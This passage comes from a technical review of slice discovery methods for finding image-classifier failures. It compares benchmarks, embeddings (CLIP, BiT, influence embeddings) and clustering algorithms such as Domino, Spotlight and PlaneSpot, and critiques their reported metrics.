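A more serious difficulty with recall is deciding which images a method should have found. Measuring recall over a whole planted group makes sense only if the classifier fails throughout the group. It nearly does in SpotCheck, where accuracy inside the blindspots is close to zero. But in Konforti and colleagues' experiment, the classifier is right on about 80% of landbirds on water. A method that returns only errors could therefore find at most about 20% of these birds, and would fail a recall threshold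 of 0.5 or 0.8 even if it found every mistake. Counting only the misclassified members of the group would correct the recall score for that method, but a method that returned the whole group would then need a separate check on precision.

The failure may also be narrower than the planted label. Plumb and colleagues note that a classifier can seem to fail on an intended blindspot when a smaller group inside it, which may have no label, causes all of the drop in accuracy. If a classifier failed on men with glasses but not on women with glasses, a slice of men with glasses would be correct, but its recall for "people wearing glasses" would be low because it leaves out the women. Researchers should therefore check accuracy on whatever subdivisions the labels allow before using recall.

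Zhang and colleagues also report a kind of recall, but they count descriptions instead of images. They asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether each returned slice was related in meaning to any of the known failure types. Precision was the share of returned slices that were related to a known type, and recall was the share of known types that the method retrieved.

| Method | Slices returned | Precision | Recall |
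|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 102 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| HiBug2 | 3,666 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

The object-detection part of the benchmark has 21 failure types, so these recall figures correspond to 19 types for GH-ESD and 15 for HiBug2. This matching tolerates both splitting and merging, but it is loose because two descriptions can be related without applying to the same images. The judge was also the language model that GH-ESD uses to write its descriptions, which may have helped GH-ESD if the model is more likely to accept its own wording. GH-ESD also has higher precision-at-10 scores, which don't depend on this judgement, but the margin is smaller.

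### Why false discoveries need a complete list

Precision for a planted slice requires labels only for that slice, but the false discovery rate requires a full list of the classifier's failures.

In the worked example, suppose that 54 of the 60 images in slice C are blurred and that the classifier does badly on blurred photos in general. Slice C then has a precision of 0.90 for a real failure, and the actual false discovery rate is zero. A researcher with labels only for the planted slice would still calculate a rate of one third.

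A slice counts as false if its best precision over the known failures is below the threshold. Adding another real failure to the list can raise that best precision but never lower it. For a fixed set of returned slices, the share counted as false using an incomplete list is therefore an upper limit on the true share, and it may be a very loose one. It also can't be used to rank methods, since the method that finds the most unlisted failures could get the worst rate.

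Checking every possible group is impractical on photographs. CelebA has 40 yes-or-no attributes, and combining up to three attribute values gives 82,240 groups. A computer could measure accuracy on each, but many would be too small for a reliable result, and some would show a large drop by chance. The search would also miss any failure that involved something outside the 40 attributes.

For this reason, Plumb and colleagues report false discovery rates for SpotCheck but not for COCO. Konforti and colleagues judge unmatched slices only by looking at examples, such as the misread 3s in MNIST-Sum, but these examples don't show how many of the other unmatched slices were meaningless.

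Zhang and colleagues could report a precision for whole slices because they had removed every mistake outside their 42 failure types, so a returned slice unrelated to those types could not correspond to any remaining errors. However, this meant that the methods were not tested on the original detectors' full set of mistakes. On the original predictions, a method would also have to separate the 42 types from the removed errors, and some of its apparent false discoveries might be real failures.

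## Which embeddings separate the planted groups

A clustering method can return a planted group only if the embedding sets that group apart. Suppose 20 of 1,000 food photos show hay. If their vectors are scattered among the others, every region of the embedding space is about 2% hay, and no algorithm can do better using position alone. If one region holds half of the hay photos and 1% of the rest, it contains 10 hay photos and about 10 others, so a slice drawn around it has a precision of about 50%.

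Most methods also use the classifier's errors, so they reach some precision even with a useless embedding. If the classifier is right on half of the hay photos and 95% of the others, it makes 10 errors on hay and 49 on other food, so 17% of its errors are on hay photos. A fair test of an embedding measures how much it improves on the precision that the errors alone provide.

A slice discovery method can fail even with a good embedding. GEORGE, which clusters the classifier's own features, could not find blond men in CelebA until its developers gave it features from an external network. Yet blond men stood out clearly in Plumb and colleagues' two-dimensional map of a blond-hair classifier's features, so GEORGE's clustering may have missed a group that the features already separated.

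Researchers have tested four main kinds of embedding on planted slices:

- **The classifier's own activations** cost nothing extra and exist for any kind of data. But the classifier learned them for one task and may have discarded whatever that task didn't need.
- **Image-only pretrained networks** learn from large collections of images without captions. The usual example is BiT (Big Transfer), which learned to label photographs.
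- **CLIP and its medical counterparts** learn from pairs of inputs and texts. Training moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.
- **Influence embeddings** describe an example by how the training data affected the classifier's loss on it.

Konforti and colleagues use the classifier's predicted concepts instead.

### Domino's comparison with a fixed slicing algorithm

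Eyuboglu and colleagues compared embeddings by running the same slicing algorithm, Domino's mixture model, on each. For photographs, they used CLIP, BiT, the classifier's final-layer activations and, as a baseline, the activations of a ResNet-50 with random weights.

CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, but few of those resemble X-rays or brain recordings. For the medical data, the team therefore trained its own embeddings on inputs paired with doctors' reports. ConVIRT and MIMIC-CLIP learned from chest X-rays of 70% of the patients in MIMIC-CXR, and no images from those patients appeared in the validation or test data. A third embedding learned from 6,254 EEG recordings.

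With simulated models, training on text helped in all three kinds of data. The table gives mean precision-at-10:

| Data | Best embedding trained with text | Score | Best embedding trained without text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | CLIP | 0.570 | BiT | About 0.48 |
| Chest X-rays | ConVIRT | 0.765 | BiT | 0.695 |
| EEG recordings | EEG and report pairs | 0.697 | Seizure classifier | 0.532 |

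CLIP scored 9 points above BiT and 23 above the random network, which therefore scored about 0.34. Much of that score probably came from the labels and predictions, although even an untrained network keeps some information about colour and texture.

Correlation slices made up 76% of the simulated X-ray settings but only 47% of the photograph settings. These slices are often large enough for a random method to score well, so the higher scores on X-rays don't show that slices are easier to see there.

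The EEG result is less certain because it comes from only 30 settings. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.605 to 0.784 with reports and 0.459 to 0.608 without, overlap slightly. But both embeddings were tested on the same settings, so comparing them setting by setting might show a clearer difference.

With trained classifiers, CLIP lost its advantage on photographs and did only as well as BiT. Both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points, which mattered because several earlier methods, including Spotlight and GEORGE, had relied on those activations.

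Eyuboglu and colleagues do not explain the tie. A simulated model may be equally likely to fail on any photo of hay, which would suit an embedding that groups images by meaning. A trained classifier might fail mainly on hay that resembles a lawn, and BiT could group those photos by appearance. Weaknesses that nobody planted could also have obscured the difference.

The 15-point gap may also exaggerate how poor a classifier's activations usually are, because Domino's classifiers started from random weights. Developers often start from a pretrained network, whose activations may retain more of the differences between images.

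### What the text contributes

The X-ray comparison does not isolate the effect of text, because ConVIRT learned from chest X-rays and BiT from photographs. An image-only network trained on the same X-rays would have been a better control. CLIP and BiT also differ in both their training images and their use of captions. The EEG comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of text, since the embedding trained on reports used the same type of network as the seizure classifiers.

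Text can help only if it describes the characteristic behind the failure. Eyuboglu and colleagues say they assume that the text includes information about attributes that might be correlated with the target. Their medical tests fit this assumption well. For example, the phrases that Domino retrieved from the reports for the EEG slices of young patients mention young age.

MIMIC-CLIP had a similar advantage. Its text encoder started from the weights of CheXbert, a language model trained to label radiology reports, and the planted X-ray slices come from labelled conditions. This embedding might do worse on a failure that no report mentions, such as one caused by a pattern from one hospital's scanner. Eyuboglu and colleagues raise a related concern that CLIP, which was trained on captions from the web, may make errors on some underrepresented groups harder to find.

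Unlike BiT, CLIP can also be used to name a slice. Domino averages the image vectors in a slice, subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class, and looks for the phrase whose vector best matches the remainder. Subtracting the class average keeps Domino from naming a slice of hay photos simply "food".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested whether Domino could name the planted slices in photographs, choosing from thousands of candidate phrases. For correlation slices, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first in 41.0% of settings and in the top ten in 55.4%. The corresponding figures were 39.0% and 48.7% for slices with noisy labels, and 34.7% and 57.4% for rare slices. A developer who read only the first phrase would get the wrong name more often than not, but a list of ten would be a reasonable starting point for looking through the images.

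### Why activations catch up on correlation slices

The classifier's activations performed much closer to CLIP on correlation slices than on the other types. The pattern was similar for X-rays, where the activations came last on rare and noisy-label slices but were competitive on correlation slices with the embeddings trained on reports.

Eyuboglu and colleagues attribute this to how the failure arises. A classifier that relies on an attribute has to encode it. The final layer computes the prediction from the activations alone, so two images with identical activations must get the same prediction. If putting glasses on a person makes the classifier more likely to predict a necktie, the glasses must have changed the activations.

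This argument doesn't guarantee that the activations record glasses separately from neckties. They could combine the evidence from both into a single quantity. Even then, a method could find people with glasses and no necktie, because their true label is "no necktie" while their activations resemble those of people wearing one. But it would have trouble distinguishing them from people with, say, a scarf that the classifier mistook for a necktie.

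Training doesn't push the classifier to encode a rare slice in the same way. A food classifier doesn't have to distinguish hay from soup, because the correct label for both is "food". If it never learned to recognise hay as food, its activations may scatter the hay photos among photos of grass, baskets and other things they resemble. BiT and CLIP were trained on many more kinds of object, so their embeddings are more likely to keep the hay photos together.

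Rare slices were the hardest type for every embedding in *Domino*, with both simulated and trained models. Eyuboglu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples. Part of the difference also comes from the metric, since chance alone gives higher precision on common slices.

### On rendered shapes, activations beat CLIP

SpotCheck gave the opposite result. Domino had a lower discovery rate than Spotlight on SpotCheck's rendered shapes. To test whether CLIP was responsible, Plumb and colleagues replaced it with the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer and left the rest of Domino unchanged.

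| Method | Embedding | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Domino | Classifier's activations | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Spotlight | Classifier's activations | 0.79 | 0.09 |

These are averages over 100 test cases, and the standard errors of Domino's two discovery rates are 0.04 and 0.03. The gain of 0.16 is about three times the uncertainty in the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When Domino and Spotlight used the same embedding, they covered almost the same share of blindspots.

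Plumb and colleagues suggest that CLIP represents photographs better than coloured shapes because it was trained on web images. How they planted the failures could also matter, since mislabelling a whole blindspot probably trains the classifier to represent it separately.

Domino's noisy-label slices don't settle which explanation is right. Activations did badly there, but at most 30% of the images in a slice had wrong labels. At that rate, a classifier is less likely to learn to treat the group differently, and in SpotCheck the same rate rarely produced a failure. Running the same replacement on the COCO photographs would be more informative, because Plumb and colleagues mislabelled whole groups there too. If activations beat CLIP on those photographs, the planting method would be the more likely explanation.

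Another SpotCheck result fits both explanations. The two methods that used the classifier's own features, Spotlight and Plumb and colleagues' PlaneSpot, were less sensitive to which attributes defined a blindspot than Domino and Barlow, which used features from other networks. An external network may represent the presence of a circle well but its stripes poorly, whereas the classifier had learned whatever distinctions it needed to fit its mislabelled training images. However, all four methods were less likely to find blindspots that depended on whether the square was above or below the middle of the image.

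### How influence embeddings work

CLIP and BiT embeddings represent what an image shows. InfEmbed, a method by Wang and colleagues, instead groups errors by their cause in the training data. It does this by applying k-means to influence embeddings.

The derivation starts with the gradient of the classifier's loss L(z) on an example z. The loss is high when the prediction is poor. The gradient ∇L(z) is a vector with one entry for each of the classifier's parameters, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter.

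Suppose someone removed a training example z′ and retrained the classifier. The parameters would shift by approximately H⁻¹∇L(z′)/n, where n is the number of training examples and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The inverse appears because parameters move further in directions where the loss is flat. Multiplying the shift by the gradient for a test example z gives the approximate change in the loss on z. Without the constant 1/n, this is the influence of z′ on z:

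I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive value means removing z′ would raise the loss on z, so z′ was helpful. A negative value means z′ was harmful.

Wang and colleagues define the cause of a prediction as the list of every training example's influence on it. Two test examples belong together if their lists are similar. With 50,000 training images, each list would have 50,000 entries, and computing them would require inverting a matrix, H. For a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, H would have more than 100 trillion entries.

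They avoid writing out H by using an algorithm, the Arnoldi iteration, that only needs to multiply H by one vector at a time. After 500 such steps, it gives an approximation

H⁻¹ ≈ M λ⁻¹ Mᵀ,

where M has one row per parameter and only 100 columns, and λ is a diagonal matrix of 100 eigenvalues. The eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in the 100 directions that the approximation keeps. If they are all positive, λ⁻¹ can be split into two equal factors, λ^(−1/2) times λ^(−1/2), with one for each gradient. The influence embedding of any example is then

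μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z),

and the approximate influence of z′ on z is the dot product μ(z′) · μ(z). Each example now has a vector of 100 numbers.

Examples with nearby influence embeddings have similar lists of influences. For two test examples a and b, the entries for a training example z′ differ by μ(z′) · (μ(a) − μ(b)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this difference is at most |μ(z′)|² |μ(a) − μ(b)|². Summing over all training examples shows that the squared distance between the two lists is at most a constant times the squared distance between the two embeddings. K-means on the embeddings therefore minimises an upper bound on the quantity that Wang and colleagues care about, though the clusters that minimise the bound may not minimise the quantity itself.

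The approximation is also less natural than it looks. It keeps the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, where H⁻¹ is smallest, and drops the flat directions, which the exact formula weights most, so it has to be justified by how well it works.

### The last-layer case

The formula is easier to interpret when only the final layer's weights count. Let x be the activations that feed into that layer, p the predicted probabilities for each class, and y a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the dot product of the gradients for two examples is

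[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′].

The first factor is error similarity and the second is feature similarity. In one example photo, a person is wearing a necktie, but the classifier gives only a 10% probability of a necktie. The table shows the error similarity between this photo and three others.

| Other photo | Predicted probability of a necktie | Error similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Necktie | 10% | 1.62 |
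| Necktie | 95% | 0.09 |
| No necktie | 90% | −1.62 |

Two missed neckties attract each other if their images have similar features, but a missed necktie and a false alarm repel each other even if their features are almost identical. A necktie that the classifier confidently recognised does little to attract or repel other images. Domino's mixture model also favours slices with one kind of error, but its user has to set a weight for labels and predictions, whereas here the loss determines the balance.

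Wang and colleagues use this product to explain which examples end up in the same slice, but the explanation is approximate. It leaves out the Hessian, which gives some directions more weight than others. It also treats a high dot product as a short distance, which is exact only when the vectors have equal lengths, and examples that the classifier gets right with high confidence have much shorter vectors.

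InfEmbed's clusters had more uniform labels than Domino's where the classifier did badly, and less uniform labels where it did well. Those short vectors may explain this difference, since an influence embedding contains little information about an example that the classifier handles easily. This lack of information does no harm when the aim is to group errors.

### InfEmbed on dcbench and SpotCheck

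Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino on settings with trained classifiers because simulated models have no gradients. The table gives mean precision-at-10, with Domino first and InfEmbed second.

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.39 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.73 |
| EEG recordings | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.81 |

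InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine comparisons. Its average gain, weighted by the number of settings of each kind, was about 10 points. The largest gains were on rare slices in photographs and X-rays, where the classifier's plain activations had been weak. Influence embeddings combine those activations with the classifier's errors and can also draw on earlier layers.

InfEmbed uses k-means on influence embeddings, while Domino uses its mixture model with CLIP vectors. Because both the embedding and the clustering method differ, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from the embedding. Running k-means on CLIP vectors, or the mixture model on influence embeddings, would separate their effects.

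Two supporting claims are less convincing than the results in the table. Wang and colleagues say that InfEmbed outperformed Domino in 1,219 of the 1,235 settings. Precision-at-10 for a single slice moves in steps of 10 points, so winning that often is hard to reconcile with an average gain of only 2 points on 176 X-ray settings with correlation slices. They may have counted ties as wins. They also report that InfEmbed's slices were more coherent, but they measured coherence by the quantity that InfEmbed's clustering minimises.

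The reported discovery rates on SpotCheck are 0.91 for InfEmbed, 0.85 for PlaneSpot and 0.64 for Domino. Replacing InfEmbed's k-means clustering with DBSCAN gave 0.92, and replacing it with spectral clustering gave 0.89. These results are better evidence for the embedding itself, since the score hardly depended on the clustering algorithm.

The ranking is less certain, because Wang and colleagues used a simpler version of SpotCheck. They give the number of varying attributes as three in one place and four in another, compared with six to eight in the original. A blindspot in their version can't be defined by five to seven values, so it covers a larger share of the images and is probably easier to find. Their discovery rates for Barlow, Spotlight and Domino are identical to those from the original test cases, which suggests they copied the rates instead of rerunning the methods.

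InfEmbed also had the highest false discovery rate in the table, at 0.15, compared with 0.07 for Domino and PlaneSpot. The table lists an uncertainty of 0.62 for InfEmbed's rate, which can't be a standard error because the rate lies between 0 and 1. It is therefore unclear how much InfEmbed increases false discoveries.

### When errors share a cause but not an appearance

Influence embeddings can group images that people would be unlikely to put together. Wang and colleagues applied a version of InfEmbed to an ordinary ImageNet classifier and looked for slices of at least 25 images with accuracy of 40% or less. One of the 25 slices it returned contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training examples that most increased the loss on this slice all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake.

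A developer could learn something from this slice, but it would probably score poorly on a benchmark. Planted slices are usually sets of images that share a visible feature, and a slice that is half snakes and half clocks would have a precision of only 50% for either. Wang and colleagues therefore aim for a different kind of coherence from the one Eyuboglu and colleagues built into their settings.

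They also planted a shortcut in X-rays used to estimate bone age. In three separate runs, they added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from the mid-puberty group, one of five age groups, and left the test images unchanged. In each run, the worst slice consisted mostly of mid-puberty X-rays. This is a weak test of the embedding, because the failing group was a whole class and anyone could have found it by checking accuracy for each label.

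More usefully, about 80% of the most harmful training examples for that slice carried the added signal. Someone looking through them would have a good chance of noticing the tag or stripe. Tracing errors back to training examples in this way is not possible with CLIP or BiT, because their vectors do not depend on how the classifier was trained.

### DINO, SigLIP and other newer encoders

The encoders in *Domino* date from 2022 or earlier. Newer options include DINO and its successor DINOv2, which learn from images without labels or captions, and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learns from image-text pairs but uses a different training objective. Several recent papers compare how these networks arrange images, but they don't test whether the networks help recover planted failures.

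*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) examines pairs of images with a similarity above 0.8 in either the CLIP or DINO embedding and below 0.5 in the other. CLIP tended to group images that showed the same type of object or contained the same text, even when their style or context differed. DINO gave more weight to visual similarity.

This difference could matter a great deal for spurious backgrounds. To find waterbirds on land, a method has to separate them from waterbirds on water. An embedding that groups birds by type regardless of background would blur that distinction, while one that responds to the whole scene might preserve it. CLIP's tendency would be more useful for a slice such as neckties on cats, where the images share an object but may look different. These predictions are based on how the encoders group images in general, and tests on planted slices could contradict them.

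Each type of encoder separates some groups that the other does not. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) introduces SPEC, a method that finds groups of images on which two embeddings disagree. DINOv2 captured some clusters that CLIP did not distinguish. One test used images from ten ImageNet classes with text labels printed over them. Since CLIP responds to writing in an image, a slice discovery method that used it might group photos by their captions or watermarks instead of by the classifier's errors.

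*KODA* (2026) also searches for groups that form a clear cluster in one embedding and a weak one in another, and applies the search to CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and SigLIP2. A developer could use such a tool to check which groups an encoder clusters weakly before relying on it for slice discovery. The tool would not show which of those groups the classifier fails on. For that, a researcher could compute embeddings of the dcbench images with each encoder and repeat Domino's comparison, keeping the slicing algorithm fixed.

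## Which slicing algorithms recover the planted groups

Once a researcher has chosen an embedding, a slicing algorithm groups the images. It can use each image's position in the embedding space and how well the classifier did on it. The algorithms differ mainly in how they combine the two. Their ranking depends heavily on the benchmark. PlaneSpot came first of four methods on SpotCheck and last of four on dcbench.

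### GEORGE, Multiaccuracy, Spotlight and Barlow

Plumb and colleagues summarise the designs of six methods, including their own, PlaneSpot:

| Method | Usual embedding | Compression | Form of a slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Classifier's activations | UMAP, to two dimensions or fewer | Gaussian cluster |
| Multiaccuracy | Variational autoencoder | None | Linear function |
| Spotlight | Classifier's activations | None | Gaussian region |
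| Barlow | Adversarially robust network | None | Branch of a decision tree |
| Domino | CLIP | PCA, to 128 dimensions | Gaussian cluster |
| PlaneSpot | Classifier's activations | scvis, to two dimensions | Gaussian cluster |

A variational autoencoder is a network trained to compress images and rebuild them, and an adversarially robust network is trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input. PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most, while UMAP and scvis are designed to keep neighbouring points together.

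GEORGE splits the data by true label, compresses the embeddings and clusters each class separately, so a cluster never mixes classes, such as people who wear neckties and people who don't. As Eyuboglu and colleagues describe it, the clustering uses only the embeddings, so it finds a group the model does poorly on only if that group's embeddings also differ from those of the rest of its class.

Multiaccuracy starts from the errors. If a classifier gives probability h to the positive class and the true label y is 0 or 1, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to h is

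1 / (1 − h − y).

This equals −10 for a necktie the classifier rated at 10%, +10 for a false alarm rated at 90%, and only about −1 for a necktie rated at 95%. Multiaccuracy fits a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to predict this number from the embedding. It then uses the regression to correct the classifier's predictions slightly, fits another regression to get a second slice, and so on. A linear function rises steadily in one direction, so it can pick out images at the edge of the embedding space but not a small cluster in the middle.

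Spotlight searches for a region where the average loss is high. It gives each image a weight that falls with distance from a centre μ,

w_i = exp(−|z_i − μ|² / 2σ²),

where z_i is the image's embedding and σ is the width of the region. It then moves the centre and changes the width to maximise the weighted average loss. Left alone, the region would shrink around the single worst image, so the user sets a minimum for the total weight, such as 2% of the data. A missed necktie and a false alarm can have the same loss, so Spotlight may put both in one slice.

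Barlow fits a decision tree, which splits the images on one feature at a time, for example by whether feature 40 is above 0.7. Each leaf is a candidate slice, and the user limits the tree's depth.

### Domino's error-aware mixture model

Domino assumes that each example belongs to one of several hidden slices. Within a slice, the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, and the true labels and the classifier's predictions each have their own probabilities. The algorithm looks for the parameters φ that maximise the log-likelihood

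ℓ(φ) = Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j = 1) · P(z_i | S_j = 1) · P(y_i | S_j = 1)^γ · P(ŷ_i | S_j = 1)^γ.

The first sum runs over examples and the second over slices. P(S_j = 1) is the share of the data in slice j, y_i is the true label and ŷ_i the prediction. The fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating how strongly each example belongs to each slice and recalculating each slice's parameters from its members.

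The weight γ controls how much labels and predictions count relative to position. Suppose 90% of the images in each of two slices show neckties, but the classifier predicts a necktie for 10% of the first slice and 90% of the second. The label and prediction of a missed necktie then fit the first slice nine times as well as the second. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, which raises that factor from 9 to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

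The weight has to be large because the position term multiplies the densities for 128 dimensions. If the missed necktie fits the second slice's position 19% better in every dimension, the two factors cancel out. With γ at 1, an advantage of less than 2% per dimension would be enough to cancel them, and the errors would hardly influence the slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, adding each image's loss to its embedding as one more number and using standard clustering. It often missed weak slices, probably because the other dimensions outweighed the loss in the same way.

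Domino's documentation lists separate weights for labels and predictions, both 1 by default. Anyone who runs the software with these defaults uses a much weaker error term than the one in the published experiments.

Expectation-maximisation also needs a starting point. K-means on the embeddings is a common choice, but it produced slices that mixed correct and wrong predictions. Domino instead starts from the confusion matrix, a table that sorts examples by true label and prediction. A yes-or-no task has four cells, for hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Domino assigns its 25 starting clusters to the cells in rotation, so each cell gets at least six. It then divides each example almost entirely among the clusters for its own cell, with a little random noise so that those clusters can develop differently.

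After fitting, Domino returns the slices with the largest value of

Σ_c |p̂_c − p_c|,

where p_c is the share of class c among the slice's true labels and p̂_c is its share among the predictions. This isn't quite the error rate. A slice with 50 misses and 50 false alarms would score zero, because half the labels and half the predictions would be positive. The score works only when each slice contains mainly one kind of error, which is what the confusion-matrix start encourages.

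### PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map

PlaneSpot handles one class at a time. It uses scvis to reduce the classifier's activations for that class's images to two dimensions, and scales each dimension to run from 0 to 1. It then adds a third dimension, w times the classifier's confidence in the correct class, where w is a weight, and fits a mixture of Gaussians to the resulting points.

PlaneSpot chooses the number of clusters using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra clusters. It then ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, which keeps a few isolated mistakes from ranking at the top. For example, a cluster with 40 errors among 50 images scores 32, while one with five errors among five images scores 5.

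### Five algorithms on CLIP embeddings

Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino's mixture model, GEORGE, Multiaccuracy and Spotlight on the same CLIP-type embeddings, so that only the slicing algorithm varied. They added a baseline, ConfusionSDM, that ignores the embeddings and returns the cells of the confusion matrix as slices.

On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, the mixture model had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.639 (95% confidence interval 0.617 to 0.660). That was 105% higher than the next best method, GEORGE, which implies that GEORGE scored about 0.31. Eyuboglu and colleagues attribute the gain on rare slices to modelling embeddings, labels and predictions together.

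The size of the lead may differ under other conditions. It is unclear from the text whether 0.639 comes from trained classifiers, simulated models or both. When Yu and colleagues ran Domino on trained classifiers from dcbench, its precision-at-10 was about 0.52 for both types of slice. GEORGE and Spotlight were also tested with a different embedding from the one in their original designs, although CLIP generally worked better than activations for photographs.

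On correlation slices in photographs, ConfusionSDM beat the mixture model. It also did well on correlation slices in X-rays and EEG recordings.

### Why the confusion matrix wins on correlation slices

A classifier that relied entirely on the misleading attribute would misclassify exactly the examples in the correlation slice, so a slicing algorithm could get a perfect score by listing the errors without grouping them.

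The baseline also works when the classifier relies only partly on glasses to detect neckties. In a sample of 1,000 portraits with a correlation of 0.6, 400 people wear both a necktie and glasses, and 100 wear only a necktie. Suppose the classifier detects 95% of the neckties on people with glasses and 40% of those on people without. It then misses 20 neckties in the first group and 60 in the second, so 75% of the misses belong to the planted slice. Ten misses drawn at random would include seven or eight slice members on average.

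Rare slices give no such advantage. In the earlier example with 20 hay photos among 1,000 food photos, only 17% of the classifier's errors were on hay, so an algorithm has to use what the images look like to do much better than that.

Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when the correlation is strong. That fits trained classifiers, which are more likely to rely on a stronger shortcut. For simulated models, whose error rates are fixed, a stronger correlation makes the slice smaller and the confusion-matrix baseline worse. In a balanced set of photographs, the slice accounts for about 62% of the errors at a correlation of 0.2 but 21% at 0.8. If the published settings contain the error in the appendix's sampling formula, their true correlations would never exceed 0.2 in balanced samples, and the slice would account for at least 62% of the errors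 in every setting.

The mixture model does worse than the cells it starts from, and the reason is less clear. One possibility is that fitting pulls clusters away from their cells. For example, a cluster of missed neckties may take in similar portraits that the classifier got right, many of which would lie outside the planted slice.

ConfusionSDM's score reflects the test more than the method's usefulness. The baseline groups all the neckties the classifier missed, which a developer already knows, and gives no indication that glasses are the common factor. It scores well because most of those neckties happen to belong to the planted slice. Precision on correlation slices is therefore hard to interpret unless a paper also reports this baseline.

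### What the 36% figure measures

The best-known result from *Domino* is that the method "accurately identifies 36% of the 1,235 slices", 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. This count depends on a cut-off for the precision score, but Eyuboglu and colleagues give no value for the threshold β in their definition of success, and they don't state the cut-off used for the 36%. They chose some of the examples in a figure using a precision-at-25 above 0.8, but don't say whether that cut-off also applies to the 36%.

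The 36% figure therefore can't be compared with a mean precision-at-10 or with another paper's success rate. A method that got six of its top ten images right in every setting would identify 100% of slices at a cut-off of 0.5 and none at 0.8. The figure also pools all types of failure, and 57% of the settings involve correlation slices, for which the confusion matrix is often enough.

### Results on SpotCheck

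Plumb and colleagues compared four methods on 100 SpotCheck cases. They gave each method only the images that contained squares and let it return up to ten slices. The standard errors are 0.03 or 0.04 for the discovery rates and 0.01 for the false discovery rates.

| Method | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 |
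| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 |

The table compares complete methods, each with its own embedding. Domino's rate rose to 0.80 when it used the classifier's activations. The three algorithms that Plumb and colleagues ran on activations scored 0.79, 0.80 and 0.88, with PlaneSpot the highest. Its lead of 0.08 or 0.09 is about twice the lead's standard error if the results are independent, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. Plumb and colleagues did not test Barlow with the other methods' features, so its low score could be due to its decision tree, its embedding or both.

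PlaneSpot's flat map seems to help. On 50 separate cases, Plumb and colleagues replaced scvis with other ways of compressing the activations:

| Compression | Dimensions | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| scvis | 2 | 0.85 |
| scvis | 4 | 0.86 |
| scvis | 8 | 0.66 |
| scvis | 16 | 0.53 |
| t-SNE | 2 | 0.86 |
| PCA | 2 | 0.70 |

Both t-SNE and scvis try to keep neighbours together, and both did better than PCA. The drop at 8 and 16 dimensions is harder to interpret. PlaneSpot's only information about errors is the single confidence coordinate, which has less influence as the number of map coordinates grows. The researchers don't mention raising w to compensate, so the extra dimensions may have outweighed the confidence. Domino's 0.80 with activations suggests that clustering can work in many dimensions when the error term is strong enough.

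As the number of blindspots in a classifier increased from one to three, all four methods found a smaller share of them, and their false discovery rates rose. Plumb and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks, including *Domino*, are too optimistic because they test classifiers with a single planted failure. Yu and colleagues did find several planted slices in many dcbench cases, but scored only the worst one.

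Every method except Spotlight also did worse on blindspots with longer definitions, which cover fewer images.

### Why the methods miss blindspots

Plumb and colleagues examined the images in the blindspots that each method failed to cover. The table gives the average share of these images in each category. Rows may not add up to 100%.

| Method | Not returned | Found, but too few | Merged with another blindspot | In an impure slice |
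|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 2% | 15% | 39% | 44% |
| Spotlight | 13% | 46% | 33% | 4% |
| Domino | 0% | 38% | 36% | 24% |
| PlaneSpot | 0% | 0% | 57% | 42% |

Merging is the largest category for PlaneSpot and the second largest for the others. It probably explains part of the decline as the number of blindspots increases, since a classifier with only one blindspot has no others to merge it with.

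Merging accounts for 57% of PlaneSpot's misses, but PlaneSpot misses so few blindspots that it merges relatively few overall. Multiplying each method's share by the proportion of blindspots it missed gives a rough merging rate across all blindspots of about 7% for PlaneSpot and Spotlight, 13% for Domino and 22% for Barlow.

PlaneSpot seems to merge blindspots more because of its clustering than its embedding. In most of its worst cases of merging, a person looking at the embedding could easily tell the blindspots apart. PlaneSpot may have used too few clusters because it sets their number with the Bayesian information criterion, but Plumb and colleagues did not test this.

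Spotlight fails differently because it searches only for high-loss regions, whereas the other methods divide up all the images. Nearly half of the images in the blindspots it missed were in a slice that belonged to the right blindspot, but Spotlight had not collected enough of that blindspot's images. Plumb and colleagues recommend dividing the whole dataset, including regions where the classifier does well. They also suggest that Barlow's kind of decision tree is a poor choice, because Barlow had the lowest discovery rate and was the only method that lost more images to impure slices than to merging.

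### How much the settings matter

Before the main experiment, Plumb and colleagues tuned one setting for each method on 20 other cases. They chose the values in bold.

| Method | Setting | Discovery rate at each value |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Minimum weight | 0.005: 0.49; **0.01: 0.88**; 0.02: 0.88; 0.04: 0.48 |
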